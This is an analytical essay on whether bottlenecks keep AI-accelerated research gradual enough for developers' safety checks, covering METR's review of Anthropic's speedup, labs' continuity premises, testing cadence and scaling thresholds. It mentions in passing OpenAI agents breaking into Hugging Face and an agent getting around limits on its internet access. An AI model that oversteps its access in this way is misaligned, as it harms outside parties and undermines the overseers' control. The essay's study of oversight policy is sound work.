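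Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern. But removing the information means the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

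Thezvi infers that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole.

Anyone can test the models that Anthropic has released, but those provide weaker evidence that progress has sped up. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newest internal models, known publicly as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, make that harder to believe. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. People outside the company will be able to check this part of the claim if Anthropic releases them or similar models.

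### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has published several estimates, and they don't rise steadily. Its February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR doubted the survey and also objected that the report's argument did not account for a possible substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. By November, METR thought something like this had happened.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would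 have been more informative than "less than two".

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

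Two later estimates come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

These numbers, published within about three months, were just under 2, at least 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, in that order. They don't form a trend, because they come from different methods and different sets of models, and some are estimates of AI's effect on research while others are estimates of the change in benchmark scores. They all indicate that progress had sped up to between 1.5 and 2 times its earlier pace. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

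### How did the forecasts do?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7, Greenblatt's forecast was clearly too low. It still isn't completely ruled out, because METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3.

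The section on partial automation gave Redwood's formula for turning faster work into faster progress. Running it backwards shows how much AI would have to help Anthropic's staff to produce a research speedup of 1.7. Progress in research itself would have to be about 2.05 times as fast, which would require a serial labour acceleration of about 3.7:

research speedup = (2/3 × 3.7^0.55) + 1/3 ≈ 1.7

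Redwood had guessed 1.55 in April, and Kwa had estimated about 2.5 from the growth in code. AI's help may have grown a great deal between spring and October, since staff had better models by then. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, the lower estimate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, the same formula gives a serial labour acceleration of only about 2, between the two spring estimates. The forecasters' error could therefore be large or negligible, depending on whether the index includes other developers' models.

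A forecast that is wrong about how fast AI will progress may still be right about where that progress leads. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at only about 6 per cent. METR's finding that AI mainly assists people rather than replacing them gives little reason to think the prediction more likely.

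METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mainly asks whether six years' worth of progress in effective compute would happen in two years, and that question is also still open. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress on its index in the year to October 2026. If the index tracks effective compute, the company would have to double its pace again, making about four years' worth of progress in the following year, to reach six.

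Thezvi says events are several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of the year. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over, which many of the sceptics dispute.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

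Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains than the company's rate of progress would suggest. According to a summary of the Claude Opus 4.5 system card quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, the median heavy user reported being twice as productive, and the mean was above three times. In March 2026, the median estimate for Mythos Preview was four times. By October, users of the best internal model reported an average of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

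METR considers the latest figures very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls on Slack without much thought. The best experimental evidence shows much smaller gains, though it is older and concerns different people. In a trial of AI tools available in late 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for developers who had taken part in its earlier experiment and by 4 per cent for newly recruited developers. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most never entered the trial.

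The two Anthropic figures could both be right if AI helps with only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on a share p of the work makes the whole 1.9 times as fast if

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12) = 1.9

This gives p ≈ 0.52, which would mean that AI makes about half of the work twelve times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest.

This calculation is only an illustration. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, p would be 25 per cent, and at 3 it would be 73 per cent. Employees may also have meant that they were 12 times as productive in their whole job, in which case the gain should not be applied to only half of it. The formula also attributes all progress to people's working time, although some progress comes from larger training runs and some of the acceleration has nothing to do with AI.

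The figures may also differ because staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as developers did in METR's first experiment. Or staff may be right about their own work, but a shortage of computing power for experiments may keep most of the gain from improving the models.

### What the evidence says about each bottleneck

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It looked at limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

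As worded, METR's finding is evidence against a stall within the next year, but it is much weaker evidence on whether progress will stay within the gradual range after that. A bottleneck could halve the benefit of AI without preventing progress, and a ceiling at five times the old pace might have no visible effect while the pace was only twice the old one.

**Work that AI cannot do.** There is good evidence that this limit still exists. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and rarely by contributing on its own. This fits the experiments in which agents handled the engineering well but gave up too early on open research questions. However, the pace of research has roughly doubled even though people are still needed, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

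**Experiment compute.** METR's data don't settle how easily cognitive labour can replace experiment compute. The table shows how much AI would have to multiply cognitive labour to produce an overall speedup of 1.9, assuming AI caused the whole speedup and the supply of experiment compute followed its earlier course. It uses the constant-elasticity formula from the section on experiment compute, with equal weights, and Redwood's assumption that research supplies two thirds of progress.

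| ρ | Increase in labour needed for a speedup of 1.9 | Highest research speedup possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 6.6 times | 22 |
| −0.4 | 8.7 times | 4.1 |
| −0.5 | 11 times | 3 |
| −1 | Impossible | 1.7 |

If AI has made staff about six times as productive, the measured pace is consistent with chips putting almost no limit on research. If it has made them 11 or 12 times as productive, the same pace is consistent with progress never exceeding three times its earlier speed. Self-reports from Anthropic's staff cover both cases. Only the bottom row conflicts with a speedup of 1.9, and it too would be possible if the true figure were 1.4. A more reliable measure of how much AI helps each researcher would therefore be more useful than a more precise measure of the company's pace.

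**Serial time** isn't among the limits that METR lists. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If those runs took the usual three months or so, they must have overlapped. The schedule suggests that long training runs don't stop a developer from producing new models every month or two. It doesn't show how much the lessons from each model improved the next, which is what matters for the feedback loop.

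Anthropic's index of benchmark scores shows no sign of a data shortage, which is what one would expect because the index is made up of well-specified tasks. The scores are therefore weak evidence against the sceptics, whose argument is mostly about work that no program can grade.

METR reports no strong diminishing returns so far and concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This counts against the idea that AI research has already become so hard that extra effort achieves little. It doesn't show that the loop of AI speeding up AI research sustains itself, which would require the pace to keep rising without faster growth in computing power. METR found that some growth rates have recently risen again, which is a first sign of this, but the evidence covers only a few months at one company.

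## Do developers' safety plans depend on the bottlenecks?

Developers have to decide how careful to be before that kind of evidence is conclusive. The safety approaches that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described all rely on a continuity premise, the assumption that capabilities won't jump far between one chance to test and correct a model and the next.

Developers need progress to be gradual because they learn about safety mostly by trying things. They test a model, find out how it misbehaves, fix what they can, and hope that most of the fixes will also work on the next model. If the next model is far more capable, they may test for the wrong dangers, and the old fixes may fail without anyone noticing.

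Bottlenecks would support this premise by keeping each step small. Whether a plan fails without them depends on how the plan defines a jump.

### What counts as a jump?

The premise has at least three versions. Continuity per unit of input means that a modest increase in computing power and research effort brings a modest increase in capability. Continuity per month means that capability grows only modestly in any month, however much effort went into it. Continuity between tests means that models change only modestly from one round of testing to the next. A simple product connects the three:

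gain between tests = gain per unit of input × input added per month × months between tests

Continuity per unit of input limits only the first term on the right. Continuity per month limits the product of the first two terms, and continuity between tests limits the product of all the terms.

Suppose we measure input by effective compute. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a tenfold increase adds about 15. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that tests every three months would find its models about 4 points better each time.

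If research went ten times as fast, effective compute would grow tenfold every five weeks, and the developer would find its models about 37 points better at each test. That is more than twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But each tenfold increase would still add 15 points, so there would be no jump per unit of input at all. (Effective compute is an imperfect measure of input because it includes the results of research as well as the hardware.)

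### Google DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety plan for AI that can match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They assume that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Under this assumption, DeepMind can prepare for the next few increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI, and test its methods as models improve.

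This is continuity per unit of input. Shah and colleagues write that "we do not rely on any restriction on the rate of progress" in calendar time. They need this caveat because they also assume automated research could plausibly start a runaway feedback loop. They find the evidence on returns to research inconclusive, but think a developer should prepare for such a loop.

They also see a significant chance that capabilities would make a large jump in a short time if AI became as good as expert machine learning researchers. They argue that their premise would still hold, since capabilities would improve faster because research effort was growing faster, and so would stay in line with the inputs.

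The argument is correct but less reassuring than it may seem. Its premise would still allow an enormous gain in capability if automation multiplied a developer's cognitive labour by a thousand in a week. The smooth relationship between inputs and capabilities would help DeepMind only if it stopped to test the models as capabilities rose. Shah and colleagues accept that there might be very little time to react. They propose having AI do much of the safety work too, so that the preparation for each model grows along with the research behind it.

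Their evidence for continuity per unit of input is fairly good. They cite a historical search that found technologies rarely improve abruptly, although it also found several jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress. They also explain why abrupt jumps should be rare when thousands of people work on a problem. If progress requires solving several subproblems, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many small contributions, which tend to average out.

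The evidence from AI itself is strongest for broad sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues cite Owen, who could predict total benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. An error that large could still hide an important change. Gadre and colleagues more accurately predicted average error on 17 tasks, to within 1 percentage point, from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power.

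Models improve less predictably on individual tasks, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went straight from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. One was GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4 on a task that other researchers had chosen to confuse language models. Both gains came with roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

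DeepMind's plan can still work despite some surprises, as long as they are small, rare and limited to narrow skills. A sudden gain in one skill is less dangerous if the model still lacks other skills it would need to cause serious harm.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge some ways the premise could fail. An ability sometimes appears before researchers find a measure that makes its growth look smooth. Someone outside the company could also discover an inexpensive way to make an already released model much more capable, giving every user abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

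A new approach to AI could cause a larger jump. Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their plan if one replaced the present approach. They argue that this is unlikely, but mainly consider the period up to 2030, about five years from when they wrote. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast, they could do five years of research in six months. The premise therefore depends partly on speed, because faster research would bring forward any change of approach that was coming anyway.

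The more recent work by Genewein and colleagues leaves the 2025 plan in place. They write that nobody knows when frictions will start to slow automated research, which supports DeepMind's decision not to count on a slow pace. They recommend tracking both the frictions and the progress of automation with quantitative measures.

### OpenAI's series of systems

OpenAI's view of continuity is partly about what would be good for society. The company wrote in an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the changes and put regulation in place. These benefits are a reason to want gradual progress, but they don't make it more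 likely.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI writes that it used to think of AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now considers the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness".

This change affects OpenAI's approach to safety. If progress were sudden, developers would have to practise by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they seem, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, they can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so OpenAI releases models one after another and studies how people use and misuse them, which it calls iterative deployment.

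Iterative deployment requires continuity between tests, because OpenAI has to learn lessons from one system before the next one arrives, and those lessons have to apply to it. OpenAI also wants to give society time to adapt. This requires continuity from month to month, because parliaments don't pass laws faster when AI companies use more computing power. OpenAI's 2025 position therefore depends on the pace of progress in a way that DeepMind's does not.

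OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" and said it might be wrong about how progress would unfold. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, still thought the approach was reckless. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. It objects to OpenAI treating uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn along the way.

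This objection is strongest when steps are large, because learning from mistakes works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from. Small steps make that more likely but don't guarantee it. OpenAI did allow for some exceptions, saying it would probably test models with unacceptable risks in secure settings and might release them only to trusted users or not at all.

By September 2026, OpenAI no longer wrote as if it could count on a comfortable pace. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thinks the systems of the next few years are likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He attributes most progress to growing computing power, but adds that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise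 OpenAI.

Pachocki does expect one bottleneck outside the five that sceptics usually discuss. He thinks a lack of confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back AI progress, and argues that developers should let their confidence in safety limit how far they scale their systems. This limit would work only if developers chose to respect it or governments made them.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave an early outline of how such a limit might work. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like this documentation to be as rigorous as aviation safety cases, but considers that difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level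 of AI capability". If each level brings problems that earlier models didn't have, lessons from the current system are less useful than OpenAI's 2025 statement suggested.

The guidelines would also make tests more frequent. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. It also suggests using versions of the model saved during training to look for weaknesses in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This would let developers find some problems before a run ends, although the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

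OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the idea to internal and public use. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from the research stage to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. In 2025 the company mostly expected the steady pace of progress to provide continuity between tests, but it now tries to create that continuity by holding models back.

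### Anthropic's Risk Report and METR's objection

In May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's summary, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how employees used the model.

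This argument is that the model currently lacks an ability, and it doesn't require a forecast of how quickly AI will improve. But it only covers models up to a certain level, so Anthropic has to make a new assessment before its models have changed too much. The argument therefore relies on models improving gradually between tests. It also directly uses one of the five bottlenecks, because the work that AI can't do is its reason for considering the models safe.

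METR judged that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. Besides doubting the survey's sample and framing, METR thought the answer options were too coarse and found that Anthropic had presented the results as if one missing answer were a "no". It recommended larger, more detailed surveys, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the case in which AI greatly speeds up research while people still do part of it. METR thought this could also contribute to a catastrophe.

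Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of researchers' work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest. Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go 5.3 times as fast, and Redwood Research's formula implies that AI progress would then be about twice as fast as without AI. Every employee could still truthfully say that the model can't replace a researcher, so an assessment that tests only for full automation would have the same reassuring result before and after the pace doubled.

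METR's findings in November were close to this example, with AI mostly assisting people while Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. Work that AI can't do may prevent full automation without keeping progress slow enough for a developer's safety checks.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

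Anthropic seems to have responded mainly by changing its reports. METR published a second version of its review alongside the original, to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. That addressed the gap METR had pointed out, although METR thought the public estimate was too reassuring.

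In November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the pace itself matters for safety, writing that "it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He was responding to METR's later assessment, not its May review. He also promised that Anthropic would explain where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already taken the findings as a sign that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi.

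### Which kinds of continuity need a bottleneck?

The table shows how each kind of continuity, listed along the top, depends on each of the five bottlenecks, listed on the left.

| Limit | Continuity per unit of input | Continuity per month | Continuity between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI cannot do | Is independent of | Is helped by | Is helped by |
| Experiment compute | Is independent of | Is helped by | Is helped by |
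| Serial time | Is independent of | Is helped by | Is helped by, if tests also happen during training |
| Data and feedback | Is independent of | Is helped by | Is helped by, mostly where work is hard to check |
| Diminishing returns | Is helped by | Is helped by | Is helped by |
| At least one limit of some kind, natural or imposed | Is independent of | Needs | Needs |

Progress can be continuous per unit of input even if nothing limits its speed, because a fast feedback loop also uses up inputs quickly. Diminishing returns still make this continuity more likely, since researchers who have already made the easy discoveries are less likely to find a major breakthrough. If AI cannot invent new approaches, as Lambert suspects, that would also support continuity by making a change of approach less likely.

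The other two kinds of continuity don't need any particular bottleneck, but they do need something to limit the pace early enough. In the constant-elasticity model from the section on experiment compute, with equal weights, a shortage of chips limits research to 4 times its old pace if ρ is −0.5 and to 32 times if ρ is −0.2. If research supplies two thirds of AI progress and the rest doesn't speed up, as Redwood assumes, overall AI progress could then go at most 3 or 22 times as fast. Suppose a developer's tests can keep up with overall progress at four times the old pace. A cap of 3 would keep progress slow enough for the tests, but with a cap of 22, progress could far outpace them before the limit took effect.

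If a developer tests only finished models, serial time could even increase how much models improve between tests, because slow training can lead to fewer models with more improvements in each. Testing models during training, as OpenAI now proposes, would reduce this problem.

A shortage of real-world feedback also helps safety plans unevenly, because skills that are easy to check, such as hacking, might still improve rapidly between tests. Pachocki reports that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones.

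A developer might be able to do without an imposed limit by running its tests every time effective compute doubled, instead of every three months. If capabilities are continuous with inputs, they would then change only modestly from one test to the next. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of growth, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months, which leaves plenty of time for testing. If it grew ten times as fast, it would double every 11 days. The developer would then have to finish its tests and fix any problems within 11 days or make the research wait, which would be an imposed limit.

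Faster tests would help, but bottlenecks can slow safety work too. Some tests need experts to judge the results, and others require watching a model over a long period. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that safety is often harder to measure than skills such as mathematics, and therefore harder to improve through training. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast. A safety problem that used to take six months to solve would then take two, and in those two months, capabilities would advance as much as they used to in 20 months.

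DeepMind's answer to acceleration is to have AI do more of the safety work, which keeps risks under control only if that work speeds up about as much as the rest of AI research. A bottleneck that affected only safety work would make the company's position worse without slowing the models' progress. None of the three companies has published measurements comparing the two speeds.

### At what speed would the checks stop working?

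METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. At twice the old pace, models would improve as much in that time as they used to in 22 weeks. At ten times the old pace, they would improve as much between the start and end of the assessment as they used to in 110 weeks, or about two years.

Whether a check still fits depends on how much change between checks is acceptable. One possible standard is a year's worth of progress at the old pace, or about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Owen's predictions covered an increase of about that size, though in ordinary computing power. The highest pace that meets this standard is

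highest speedup = 12 months / months between checks

The table applies it to each company. OpenAI's row uses the time from July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, to its first guidelines for safety cases at the end of September. DeepMind's row uses the three-month testing schedule assumed in the example above, not DeepMind's actual schedule.

| Company | Check | Time | Highest speedup |
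|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A round of tests | 3 months (assumed) | 4 |
| OpenAI | Guidelines based on an incident | 2 to 3 months | 4 to 6 |
| Anthropic | Public risk reports, February and August 2026 | 6 months | 2 |
| Anthropic | METR's outside assessment | 11 weeks | 4.7 |

These numbers are rough, and a stricter standard of six months' worth of progress would halve all of them. None of the companies has said that its procedures would fail at a particular speed. But judging by the table, the procedures would start to fall behind at between two and six times the old pace. A bottleneck that still let research speed up 20-fold would therefore do little to help any of them keep up.

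Anthropic's risk reports are already close to their limit. At 1.9 times the old pace, its models make more than 11 months of progress, measured at the old pace, in the six months between reports. The company also tests individual models and describes the results in system cards, but it makes its overall argument about automated research in the risk reports. METR's review of the first report appeared three months after the report was published.

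It would take a smaller speedup to threaten OpenAI's aim of giving society time to adapt than to threaten its technical procedures. Suppose a government needs two years to understand a new risk and pass a law about it. Even if AI progress only doubled in speed, the law would arrive after what used to be four years' worth of progress. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement.

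METR's May review also shows how faster progress would weaken a kind of evidence that developers now rely on. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been available for months without anyone reporting that it had automated a whole field. If progress were ten times faster, three months of waiting for similar evidence would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The developer would probably have stopped using the model by the time it could learn that the model had been safe.

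## If the bottlenecks are weak, what do the plans fall back on?

If research doesn't slow down by itself, developers can set thresholds that call for stronger precautions once AI speeds up research by a certain amount, slow down on purpose, or use the same AI researchers to speed up safety work. How well each option would work depends on how fast research is moving. METR estimates that Anthropic's speedup is already close to 2, while speedups of 5 and 10 are still hypothetical.

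### Thresholds for faster research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed threshold. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", which means capabilities improving at double the pace.

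The pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a year at double the pace brings two ninefold increases, or 81-fold growth. An earlier version of the policy could have meant a doubling of researchers' productivity instead, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. The change matters because many employees already believed that AI had more than doubled their output.

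The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The High level calls for stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

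The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels without giving a number for either. The lower level applies when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The higher level applies when AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Both levels call for tighter security, and DeepMind would also review the safety case before using such a model widely inside the company.

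A speedup of 2 therefore meets Anthropic's threshold and may meet DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold for pace requires progress to be five times as fast, and most of the checks in the previous section would fall behind before then.

OpenAI's threshold has the stronger consequence, though. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. It also plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. None of these measures slows research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the obligation as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, and Anthropic describes those as public goals, not hard commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the policy was stricter before February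 2026 and required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in one situation, when it has or is about to have a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That situation seems unlikely while the leading American developers are only a few months apart.

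### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on METR's November report and the text of the policy. On 2 November, three days before the report came out, Anthropic had said only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic agreed that it had met it, though for a different reason. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic wrote that it based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

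The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the margin was narrow. Thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of its 100 refits of the trend gave a result of 2 or more. Thezvi concludes that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as past the threshold, though these numbers don't establish whether it was.

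The dispute over current models affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk reports. Its policy requires one if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. For other reports, the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, and that review can be private. A decision based on future models may therefore leave reports on today's models without an automatic outside review. METR reviewed the August report anyway, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models hadn't crossed the threshold, according to Zinner.

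### Why thresholds are met late

Benchmarks measure models that already exist, so faster research shows up in the scores only after it has gone on for months. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

A rough calculation shows how long the delay could be. At the old pace, models gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 1.25 a month. Suppose a developer can't distinguish a faster trend from noise until its models score 5 points above the old one. If progress becomes s times as fast, then

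months until the developer notices = 5 / (1.25 × (s − 1))

This gives a detection time of four months at a speedup of 2, one month at 5 and about two weeks at 10. In that time, the models improve as much as they used to in 8, 5 and 4.4 months, respectively. Large accelerations are therefore easier to catch than small ones, if the developer always has a new model to score. But Anthropic's recent training runs finished a month or two apart, so a speedup of 10 could go unnoticed for longer than two weeks.

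Requiring the faster pace to last makes the delay longer. If "several months" in OpenAI's framework means three, its models would make 15 months' worth of progress before they met the pace test at five times the old pace, and 30 months' worth at ten times. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning.

Anthropic once tried to allow for the delay with a safety margin. Its tests were meant to show that a model would stay safe even after a sixfold increase in scale. Effective compute takes about nine months to grow sixfold at the old pace, but if progress were 2, 5 or 10 times faster, it would take 4.7 months, 1.9 months or four weeks. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict confidently enough with its methods to establish such a margin. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to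 rush them. This improves each test but gives models more time to change between tests.

A company can avoid the delay by acting on expected progress, as Anthropic did in November, but outsiders then have to trust its forecasts. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them.

### Slowing down on purpose

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic. He called on developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as ETV Bharat quotes him. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

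Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They could see unreleased models and plans for the next training run, so they might notice an acceleration before it appeared in published scores. They wouldn't slow research themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all backed the wider call to slow down.

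In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI was responding to incidents, and if progress is ten times as fast, a developer that waits for an incident may get its first warning too late.

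In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. Anthropic's latest delay, which wasn't a response to an incident, moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others.

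Amodei also announced what he calls a speed limit on AI improving itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to develop later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

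Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule only delays the next increase in speed. At a steady speedup of 5, research would continue at about five times the old pace throughout the 14 days. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, which barely limits progress. A 90-day wait allows four, but if each generation doubled the pace, a speedup of 2 would still grow to 32 within a year. The waiting period would therefore also need to get longer if the gains got larger.

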